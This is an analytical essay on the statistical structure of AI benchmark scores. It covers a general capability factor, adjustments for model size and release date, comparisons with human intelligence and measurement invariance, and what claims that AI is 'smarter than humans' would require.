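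The subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with each other. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's score from the logarithm of model size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask, and removing its effect lowered the average correlation to 0.48. By the formula above, we would expect this drop if size explained about 31% of the variance on every subtask, which is near the middle of the observed range.

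After the correction, the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the correction and six afterward. With thousands of models, random data produce only tiny factors, so parallel analysis counts even minor real ones. The first factor is still far larger than the rest, and three quarters of the original average correlation remains.

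Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. The argument starts from an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, in which the first accounted for 72% of the common variance and had the highest loadings on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Size explained 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor. Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which works in two steps:

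capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

converted score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

In the first step, size affects each of several capabilities, but models of the same size can still differ. In the second, the capabilities determine the scores, apart from errors specific to each subtask. The scores have to be converted because they flatten out near the bottom and the top. If c is the score from guessing, the conversion is:

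converted score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

Kearns also allowed for differences in difficulty between subtasks. On a question with two options, the chance score c is 0.5, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0 and a score of 0.90 becomes log(0.40/0.10), or 1.39. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 then counts about as much as moving from 0.75 to 0.85.

The dominant factor disappears in the new model, where the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But when Kearns converted the scores and left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. So converting the scores split the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing.

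The split is also weak evidence against a general factor, because the statistical model allows its factors to correlate. Scores on the three largest factors all rise with model size, so the factors probably do correlate, and a general factor could explain why. The first factor, which includes counting objects and reading simple tables, improves in fairly small models. The second, which includes sarcasm and judgments about causes, improves in larger ones, and the third, which requires tracking changes over many steps, appears mostly in the largest. The three factors could be different abilities or different levels of difficulty.

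Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity. This shows that size helps predict an AI model's scores, but not that the general factor reflects size alone.

The predictions are a better test. Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the missing subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives average squared errors on the converted scale, where lower is better.

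| Predictor | Average error | Subtasks on which it had the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0 of 19 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 | 0 of 19 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 19 of 19 |

The evidence that the structured model predicts better than principal components is weak. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a fair coin tossed 19 times would land heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. Kearns's own test also found no significant difference. About 70% of the model's advantage in average error comes from one subtask, working out when a person was free during a day.

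Size alone did much worse than either alternative, which weakens the claim that the general factor is a proxy for size. Models' results on other subtasks contain a lot of information that their size doesn't. Some of that information may reflect progress over time, because Kearns didn't remove the effect of release date, and a recent model with 8 billion parameters can easily beat an older one with many more.

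### Removing release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release date instead. The data are a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same way, which avoids the differences in harness and scoring that affected some earlier analyses. Each row is a configuration, meaning one model with one reasoning setting.

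Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds only about an hour before collecting the data. Of 548 configurations, 421 had enough scores to include, and the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (working at a computer's command line), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (customer service with software tools). The others cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

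Before any adjustment, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79% of the variance. Only one factor met the criterion for parallel analysis, since the first eigenvalue (9.53) was above its cutoff of 1.79 and the second (0.91) was below its cutoff of 1.57.

Zhu extracted three factors and measured the first one's share of the common variance. With only one factor, that share would always be 100%, even if the factor had weakened. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences in models' scores on it (R² = 0.505). When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, using a straight-line trend, and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

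That drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop or with a loss of more than 40% of the original share. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reports the prediction as failed, but a miss of 0.1 points is not meaningful with an interval that wide. The threshold was also arbitrary, because Zhu acknowledges basing it on a misreading of Kearns's 72% and 41% as the effect of correcting for size.

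The result also depended heavily on which rows were in the table. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the table shrank from 96 rows to 89. The first factor's share before adjustment rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the drop after adjustment grew to 24.1 points, leaving 66.1%. Removing seven rows should not change a dominant factor's share by 16 points.

The 74.5% is probably low because of how the software placed the factors. The three factors have sums of squared loadings of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, which total 10.45, and 7.79 is 74.5% of that. But the method doesn't place the first factor where it would capture the most common variance. A rough calculation, which is not in Zhu's paper, gives the share it would capture there. The twelve benchmarks have a total variance of 12, which leaves 1.55 specific to single benchmarks, or about 0.13 each. The first principal component weights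 the benchmarks nearly equally, so about 0.13 of its eigenvalue of 9.53 is specific variance and about 9.4 is common. That is 90% of 10.45, close to the 90.2% from the smaller table and the 91.8% and 94.5% from converted scores and from ranks.

The share of the first of three factors is an unstable measure of how strong the general factor is. In a further check on 58 models with published estimates of training computation, adjusting for release date lowered this share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that this is because date and computation overlap. Overlap would explain a similar drop, but not a smaller one, because adjusting for both always removes at least as much variance from each benchmark as adjusting for date alone.

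Parallel analysis kept exactly one factor both before and after the date adjustment. Putting 0.79 and a date share of one half into the formula for w gives an estimated average correlation of about 0.58 among models of the same date. Date probably explains less of a single benchmark than of the factor, because each benchmark's scores also depend on things specific to that benchmark. With a date share of 40%, the remaining correlation would be 0.65. Given these two correlations, the first component of twelve benchmarks would explain between 62 and 68% of the total variance. Removing a straight-line trend instead of a curved one makes little difference here, since the straight line explained 47.7% of the variance in factor scores and the curve 50.5%.

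The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, because there was only one factor to keep after adjusting for release date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01. A difficult coding benchmark (0.82) and a general knowledge test (0.69) also loaded on it, so "economic" doesn't describe it very well. Another factor mainly reflected CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which most models score close to zero. Two of the three pairs of factors were strongly correlated, at 0.67 and 0.72. Using several factors predicted held-out benchmarks slightly better than using a single index, but this was true for academic benchmarks as well as economic ones.

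### Whether to adjust at all

Whether to remove the effect of release date depends on the question. A company choosing among models released this autumn isn't helped by knowing that they all beat models from 2023, or by a correlation that comes from comparing the two groups. For this purpose, release date is a confounder, an outside influence that makes two things look more closely related than they are. The same is true for a researcher who wants to know whether models that are unusually good at one thing for their time are unusually good at others.

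The trend is part of the answer if the question is how much AI has improved, or whether next year's models will be better at all kinds of tasks. Twelve-year-olds can read and calculate better than eight-year-olds, and a study of mental growth that removed the effect of age would remove the growth it was meant to measure. Zhu similarly argues that the adjustment removes real progress along with anything else that changes over time.

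The adjustment is hardest to interpret when the question is whether models have one underlying ability. If they do, and developers raise it every year, release date will explain much of that ability, and subtracting date will remove much of what the researcher is looking for. If models instead have many separate skills, and developers improve all of them every year, the unadjusted scores will show a general factor that doesn't exist among models of one date. Distinguishing these cases requires the adjustment, since strong correlations should remain after it only in the first case, but the adjusted analysis will understate how much of the progress came from the common ability.

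The case for removing size is weaker. In Kearns's own model, size affects capabilities, which then affect scores. If larger models are better at everything because size increases a general ability, we should expect a strong correlation between size and the general factor. Finding a cause of an ability doesn't show that the ability is an illusion. Human g also correlates with total brain volume, at 0.28 in the UK Biobank study, and researchers don't subtract brain volume from test scores before estimating g. The relationship is much closer in AI, where size explained 47% of the variance in Kearns's first factor, compared with about 8% for brain volume and g, but the same reasoning applies.

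Removing size helps answer the narrower question of whether one developer's models do better than another's of the same size on a wide range of tasks. Any such advantage must come from something else, such as better data or training methods. The average correlation of 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data suggests that these advantages are often broad. It can't show whether they come from a single ability, since a developer with better data for one subject may well have better data for others.

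### Models released at about the same time

The most direct approach is to compare only models released within a short period, with no adjustment. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) did this in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, a study of how well language models can guess other systems' scores. They used 44 systems released after about June 2026, when the training data of their most recent language models ended. Their table of scores dates from late November, so the systems' release dates were at most about half a year apart.

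A system's scores on some benchmarks predict its score on another much better than its release date does. Shan and colleagues used published scores on other benchmarks to predict which of two systems would do better on a given one, and were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86 between a benchmark and the prediction from the others, so the others predict about three quarters of the variance. In a separate set of older systems, picking the newer of the two was right only 64% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

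This is strong evidence that the general factor doesn't depend on mixing generations of models. Size or cost could still explain it, because developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and the 44 systems probably include both.

The estimates that allow for release date agree fairly well. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, allowing for date reduced the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%, and the rough calculation from Zhu's data gives 62 to 68%. The first estimate comes from five benchmarks and the second from twelve more varied ones, so the second is probably closer to what a varied set of tests would give. A single factor therefore probably explains around two thirds of the differences in benchmark scores among models of one period. It is fairly certain that there is one dominant factor, since it appeared with each method and in each data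 set, but its exact size is uncertain because the date-adjusted results rest on 19 models in one case and 96 configurations in the other.

It is much less certain how much of the general factor would remain if the models were also alike in size and training compute. Kearns's 49% is the best available figure, but it comes from multiple-choice questions in a single benchmark and from open models released at different times. Zhu could adjust for both date and compute in only 58 models, which is too few to settle the question. A much better estimate would require the leading companies to publish the size and training compute of their models.

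## How the structure differs from that of human intelligence

The AI general factor resembles human g in that test-takers who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The two differ in most other respects, although some of the differences come from the choice of tests and test-takers.

| Feature | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the general factor | 40 to 50% of total variance | 66 to 75% of total variance |
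| Group factors beneath it | 16 or 17 broad abilities, depending on the count, such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory | None to eight, varying by study |
| Test-takers | Separate individuals from a defined population | Related products of a few developers, with no agreed population |
| Stability over time | Scores at 11 and at about 80 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 | A released model changes little, but newer ones soon replace it |
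| Reliability of the tests | 0.75 to 0.88 for Wechsler subtests | Median of 0.97 for question sets, much lower for some multi-step tasks |
| What the factor predicts outside the tests | School results, job performance, health | Little evidence so far |

### Whether the AI factor is really stronger

The difference in strength is the least certain difference in the table, because correcting for measurement error raises the human correlations more than the AI ones. Ilić and Gignac's paper does not include this correction, but with it, the AI tests they analyzed correlate at 0.75. The verbal Wechsler subtests correlate at about 0.65 if their reliability is 0.88, and at about 0.74 if it is 0.78, which nearly eliminates the gap.

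The AI figure uses the tests' median reliability of 0.97, which is too high for four of the twelve tests, whose reliabilities are between 0.72 and 0.87. Correcting each pair of tests with its own two reliabilities gives an average correlation of 0.80. That is slightly too high, since a few pairs come out above 1, which is impossible. A figure between 0.75 and 0.80 would still put the AI tests a little above the human verbal tests.

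Ilić and Gignac suspected that long tests might explain the high correlations, so they looked only at the six shortest tests, and the average correlation fell to 0.63. The pair-by-pair correction brings it back to about 0.75. Short AI tests therefore seem to correlate less mainly because they are less reliable, which is also why short human tests correlate less.

The range of ability in the sample matters as much as the error. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate only when their questions are of the right difficulty to separate the test-takers. If the spread of general ability among the models were a little under 60% as wide and nothing else changed, the average correlation would fall from 0.73 to about 0.47, the usual figure for humans.

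IQ tests compare people with others of their own age, so the fairest comparison uses AI models released around the same time. Rough estimates from Zhu's data put the average correlation between benchmarks for such models at 0.58 to 0.65. For varied batteries of human tests, the average is 0.56 to 0.67 after correction for measurement error. These ranges nearly coincide, so after allowing for error and release date, there is no good evidence that the general factor is stronger in AI models than in people. There is no good evidence that it is weaker either, because the AI benchmarks cover a narrower range of content.

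### The missing broad abilities

No study has found the broad abilities of human intelligence in AI benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four of them and failed, and the factors in other studies, such as "precision" or "core language modeling", don't match the human ones. Either models lack these abilities as separate dimensions, or the benchmarks don't measure them well enough for a factor analysis to find them.

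The benchmarks are the more likely explanation for most of the list. Ilić and Gignac name seven broad abilities that psychologists study most often, but their battery had no tests of three of them: visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed. Two of their three tests of fluid reasoning were mathematical, so the tests were unlikely to separate fluid reasoning from quantitative knowledge.

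The one group factor found in the AI results combined knowledge with reading, which isn't clearly different from the human pattern. In a cited study of 6,701 schoolchildren, specialized knowledge and reading ability correlated at 0.91. Since human test batteries barely separate the two, we shouldn't expect twelve AI benchmarks to do so.

Memory is the best candidate for a real difference. People find memory tests hard because they lose track of what they have just seen or heard. A language model receives the whole conversation again at every step, so it doesn't have to hold a short list in mind in the same way. If models rarely fail these tests, their scores won't differ, and an ability can't produce a factor unless test-takers differ on it. Processing speed is another problem because a model's response time depends partly on the computers that run it.

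### Three tests of basic cognition

More direct evidence comes from tests that psychologists designed to isolate basic abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which found that one factor explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models, also adapted three such tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition and gave it to ten models released in 2025.

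- **Raven's matrices** measure fluid reasoning. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one cell missing and works out what belongs there.
- **Spatial working memory** involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the rate of avoidable errors.
- **The Wisconsin card sorting test** measures cognitive flexibility. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as color or shape, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

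Each test had a text version and an image version. The best models matched or exceeded the human volunteers on the text versions of all three tests. They did worse on the image versions, and adding text to the images rarely closed the gap completely. People, by contrast, did better on the image version of Raven's matrices. They averaged 81% on it in earlier research, but only 43 to 44% on the text version, which had nine volunteers for each answer format.

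In the memory test, people had trouble remembering their earlier moves, whereas the models had trouble using information they had been given. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard image version. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the image came with a text description, although the text added no new information about the state of the game.

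Human and AI scores on this test therefore reflect partly different abilities, even though the task has the same name. This difference is a weakness in the design as well as a finding. The researchers argue that their version still tests how people and models manipulate information, but it no longer tests how well they retain it, and retention is much of what makes the original hard.

A model's average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks, so basic cognition and general capability mostly went together. But the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmark average. In people, matrices are a standard test of fluid reasoning, which is usually among the best indicators of g. If the 0.09 held up in a larger sample, it would be one of the sharpest differences between the structure of intelligence in models and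 in people.

Ten models are too few to establish that. In a sample of ten, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and the interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The image version also correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, which suggests a separate visual reasoning factor, but that figure comes from only six models. A model that misreads the picture will also fail the puzzle, so the low correlation could reflect how well models read images more than how well they reason. Distinguishing between these explanations would require several visual tests and at least a hundred models.

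### Who takes the tests

A human test has a target population, such as English-speaking adults, and its publisher estimates the loadings and averages from a sample of it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI models have no such population. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a very small number of base models. Researchers also disagree about what counts as one test-taker. Some treat a model as an individual, while others treat it as a population because it gives different answers when told to play different people.

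A general factor describes variance within a particular population, which is harder to define for AI models than for people. A psychologist can say that g explains 45% of the variance among adults in a country, and another can check this with a new sample. The variance among AI models depends on which models companies released and which ones the researcher included. Models also go out of date quickly, so a later study would test different models, often on different benchmarks.

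Even among models, a single benchmark may measure more than one thing. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 in chemistry. If further training on legal text raised a model's law score by 10 points and lowered its chemistry score by 10, its average over the law and chemistry questions combined would rise by about 7 points. Ranking models by that average would mean counting the change as a gain in general intelligence, which would be odd.

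A model's score can also vary between identical runs. In the NeuroCognition experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version of the memory test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three runs. The high reliabilities that Ilić and Gignac report don't measure this variation, because they show only that the questions within a test rank the models consistently. Overall, differences between models were still much larger than differences between runs, but a single run of such a task is weak evidence about any one model.

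### What the factor predicts

Human g is linked to school results, job performance and health, but the AI factor has no comparable record of links to outcomes outside the tests. The closest evidence so far comes from only 13 models, whose average task scores were compared with users' preferences on Chatbot Arena.

Correlations with further benchmarks can't fill this gap. Sühr and colleagues describe an imaginary benchmark, IntelliBench, whose makers claim it measures intelligence because it correlates with other benchmarks said to do so. If those benchmarks measure something else, such as the amount of computation used in training, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench measures that too.

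High reliability doesn't show that scores predict behavior either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had models describe themselves on 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five factors with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but the models' scores on these factors had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior. Benchmarks test performance rather than self-description, so they probably predict behavior much better than this, but their reliability alone can't show that they do.

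### Measurement invariance

Similar factors in people and models wouldn't be enough to compare their scores. That requires measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check this with the usual factor equation, in which an intercept, the score expected at a fixed level of ability, takes the place of the mean. They usually proceed in steps, each stricter than the one before:

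- **Same pattern:** the same tests go with the same factors in both groups.
- **Same loadings:** a given difference in ability makes the same difference to the score in both groups.
- **Same intercepts:** people and models with equal ability have equal expected scores on every test.

Full invariance also requires the residuals, the parts of the scores that the factors don't explain, to match across groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) stresses that researchers can't interpret direct comparisons between groups until they have established equal intercepts, or the equivalent for answers on a rating scale.

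Suppose, for example, that people average 50 on both a knowledge test and a picture puzzle, and that each standard deviation of ability adds 10 points. For models the loadings are also 10, but the intercept is 70 for the knowledge test, because they are trained on far more text than people read, and 30 for the puzzle, because they process images poorly. A model with average human ability would score 70 and 30. On the human scale, it would be two standard deviations above average on the knowledge test and two below on the puzzle.

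Factor analyses of AI models and of people could produce identical loadings even if the two groups' scores could not be compared. To put both groups on one scale, researchers need at least some tests that are known to work the same way in both.

### Evidence from exam questions

The most relevant evidence on intercepts comes from studies of which exam questions are hard. If questions work the same way for students and models, the ones that are harder for students should also be harder for models, even if models do better overall.

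Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested about 20 models on more than 4,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SAT and Cambridge reading tests. They used the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, β:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

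A question's difficulty corresponds to the intercept. If the exam were invariant, the questions would have the same order of estimated difficulty for models and students, apart from error.

Li and colleagues asked the models to judge how hard each question was for students, and the judgments matched the real difficulties only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. Difficulties estimated from the models' own mistakes matched the difficulties for students even less, and many questions that were hard for students were trivial for models. The models' judgments also agreed more with one another than with the student data.

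This comparison is not a formal test of invariance, and it probably exaggerates the mismatch. In the Rasch model, a question's difficulty depends only on how many test-takers get it right, so 20 AI models can separate a thousand questions into at most 21 levels. Questions that every AI model answers correctly all tie for easiest. The SAT data have only three levels of difficulty, which lowers the correlation further.

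Other results are mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of question difficulty for models can match much of the order for humans, but the match varies widely between subjects and tests. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) also used the Rasch model and found that AI models' results on China's college entrance exam did not follow the human pattern of difficulty. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) used quiz questions to score people and question-answering systems on the same scales, but scored each on several skills because a single dimension was too limiting.

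NeuroCognition adds a little evidence that the best models may be closer to people. It compared where people and models did well and badly across the tests. The rank correlation between two people's results was typically 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with the human pattern was also 0.79 and GPT-5's was 0.72, while those of the other eight models were near zero or negative. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that stronger models converge on a shared pattern of difficulty that differs from people's, though the two studies used very different tasks. On present evidence, equal intercepts look unlikely for most models and most tests, and should not be assumed without checking.

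### Lessons from personality questionnaires

Researchers have examined invariance more thoroughly with personality questionnaires, which are only an analogy for intelligence tests because their questions have no right answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the questionnaires did not measure the same traits in the models of the time as in people. For example, the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in people but 0.25 in GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to that statement and only 6% in GPT-4's. The GPT-4 sample was one model answering 100 times, which is a questionable stand-in for a population.

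A dominant component can also reflect something other than what the tests were designed to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. One component explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores, about as much as g explains in human ability tests. It reflected partly how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily experiences, and partly how much it tended to give socially desirable answers.

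Comparing loadings directly can mislead as well. The standard index is Tucker's φ, which compares a set of loadings a from one group with a set b from another:

φ = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Researchers often treat a congruence coefficient (φ) of 0.95 or more as a sign that two factors are equivalent. But when all the loadings are positive, as they are on a general factor, φ is high almost automatically. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models. The best indicator of the factor in people is then the worst in models, yet φ is 1.64 / 1.74, or 0.94.

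Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured how much of the apparent similarity arises by chance. They had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees and compared the resulting factors with those from 263 actual employees. They then shuffled the questions in the models' results to destroy any real match and recalculated φ.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
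|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest φ, but most of it would have appeared by chance. On work performance, all 30 models with a usable factor solution scored well above the shuffled results, so the match was real. The general factor was also stronger in the models than in people, with a share of the common variance that was 8 to 12 percentage points higher on average across the four questionnaires. Any study that claims to find human g in benchmark scores should include a similar shuffling test and report whether the same kinds of test have the highest loadings in both groups.

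### Similar tasks within one system

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. A model may do well in advanced mathematics and then fail an elementary school problem, or answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. This difference between people and AI seems to contradict the general factor altogether.

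One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size of those five doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added. Current models are much stronger, so the example is better evidence of what kind of mistake can occur than of how often it occurs now.

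The high correlations show that models that do better than others on one test tend to do better on other tests too, but Mitchell is asking whether a model that can solve one version of a problem can also solve another. Suppose three models solve 60, 75 and 90% of ordinary word problems, and 30, 45 and 60% of the same problems with an irrelevant detail added. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find one general ability. Yet every model loses 30 points because of a detail that shouldn't matter.

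For people, we usually answer that second question from experience. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions, because people tend to learn these skills in the same order. The inference depends on knowing which tasks people find harder, and the exam studies suggest that this order of difficulty often doesn't hold for models. Read this way, Mitchell's point is mostly about unequal intercepts, which correlations can't detect.

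The contrast with people is probably less sharp than Mitchell suggests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open models on everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both. People who solved one problem did not reliably solve another that seemed to need the same understanding. Ordinary conversation hides this inconsistency in people, so part of the apparent difference may come from testing models more harshly.

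The same study found that the models made very similar mistakes. This helps explain how uneven performance and a strong general factor can coexist. When nearly all models fail at the same variation of a task, their average score on it drops, but their ranking, and therefore the correlations, stay mostly unchanged.

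## What the correlations say about "smarter than humans"

In July 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that the most advanced AI models were already smarter than almost everyone. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold.

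In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI more specifically, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most jobs as a whole. By that standard, Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. From a single prompt, the model turned a tiny light-up keyboard into a game console with six games. It also recreated a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 as a website covering 35 major works, a job Mollick thinks would have taken people months.

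The first version of that website was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed such problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out.

The general factor only describes how models compare with one another. A strong factor suggests that models have a general ability and that newer models have more of it, but it doesn't show that AI is smarter than people.

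### Correlations ignore levels

Suppose three models score 75, 85 and 95 on task A, and 15, 25 and 35 on task B. People average 50 on both tasks. The two sets of model scores correlate perfectly, even though all three models are well above the average person on A and well below on B.

Raising or lowering every model's score on a task by the same number of points doesn't change the correlation. The models would beat the average person on both tasks if they each scored 60 points higher on B, and would lose on both if they each scored 60 points lower on A, but a factor analysis would give the same result in both cases.

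Real scores show the same thing. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave nine tests to six of Google's Gemini models. The models averaged 98% on vocabulary but only 57% on completing visual patterns. The correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published scores, is still about 0.88, mostly because newer models did better on both.

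A model's score on the general factor has the same limitation. A model that scores well above average today could be average among next year's models, even though its abilities haven't changed. The score also doesn't show how the model compares with people. Researchers would have to give people the same tests to find that out.

### Three meanings of "smarter"

People who call AI smarter than humans could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

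| Meaning of "smarter" | What a comparison with people requires |
|---|---|
| Better at every task | A list of tasks, with human results on each |
| Better on a weighted average | The same, plus a common unit and a weight for each task |
| Higher on a common factor | Tests that relate to the factor in the same way in people and models |

The most demanding meaning of "smarter" is being better at every task, because a single exception rules it out. It is also the least arbitrary, because nobody has to decide how much each task counts. But it often can't be used to rank two people, or a model and a person. If a chemist knows more chemistry and a lawyer knows more law, neither is smarter in this sense, and the same is true of a model and a person with different strengths.

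A weighted average always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on the weights:

| Task | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 90 | 60 |
| Programming | 80 | 60 |
| Visual puzzles | 30 | 70 |
| Average with equal weights | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Average with half the weight on visual puzzles | 57.5 | 65.0 |

Whether the model or the person counts as smarter depends on how the tasks are weighted, and the scores don't determine the right weights. The model has the higher average if all three tasks count equally, but the person does if visual puzzles get half the weight. If visual puzzles have weight w and the other two tasks share the rest equally, the model's average is 85 − 55w and the person's is 60 + 10w, so the person's is higher when w is above about 0.38.

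Mollick's definition, "most human experts at most intellectual tasks", is a version of the weighted average. Each task counts as a win or a loss, and the AI needs more wins than losses. The result depends on how finely someone divides up the tasks. An AI that is better at programming than at literary judgment would do better on a list with ten kinds of programming and one kind of literary judgment than on a list with one of each.

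Averages also favor breadth. If ten specialists take ten professional exams, and each scores 90 in their own field and 30 in the others, each specialist averages 36. A model that scores 70 on every exam averages nearly twice as much, so it can be smarter than any person by this measure and still do worse than the relevant specialist on every exam.

The choice of weights matters much less when comparing models with one another, because a strong general factor means that most tests rank them similarly. This helps justify scores like Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes as combining nine evaluations in four groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The argument doesn't extend to comparing models with people, because a model's strengths and weaknesses differ far more from a person's than from another model's.

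Defining "smarter" as higher on a common factor would avoid the arbitrary weights, because the data would determine how much each test counts. But this definition requires measurement invariance between people and models. No one has established that, and the evidence from exam questions makes it doubtful.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up. Such a limit treats smartness as a measurable amount.

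Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified this assumption. Brock draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances are related "both ordinally and additively". Length qualifies because a two-meter plank is as long as two one-meter planks end to end. Showing that an attribute has this structure is a separate scientific task, and Michell accused psychologists of designing tests without doing it first.

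An IQ score shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group. The scale has no zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Brock compares the IQ scale to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz is at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

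Averages of ranks, like ratios of ranks, can badly misrepresent the quantities being ranked. On the Mohs scale, a topaz and a diamond average 9, the same as two pieces of corundum. On a scale of actual hardness where topaz is 1, corundum is 2 and diamond is 8, so the topaz and diamond average 4.5 while the two pieces of corundum average 2.

Brock's objection is therefore strong against Altman's statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That formula implies that doubling the resources always adds the same amount of intelligence, which is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence. The objection is also strong against averages of test scores that have no natural unit. It is weak against the claim that an AI does better than people at every task, because that claim requires only ranking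 AI and human performance on each task.

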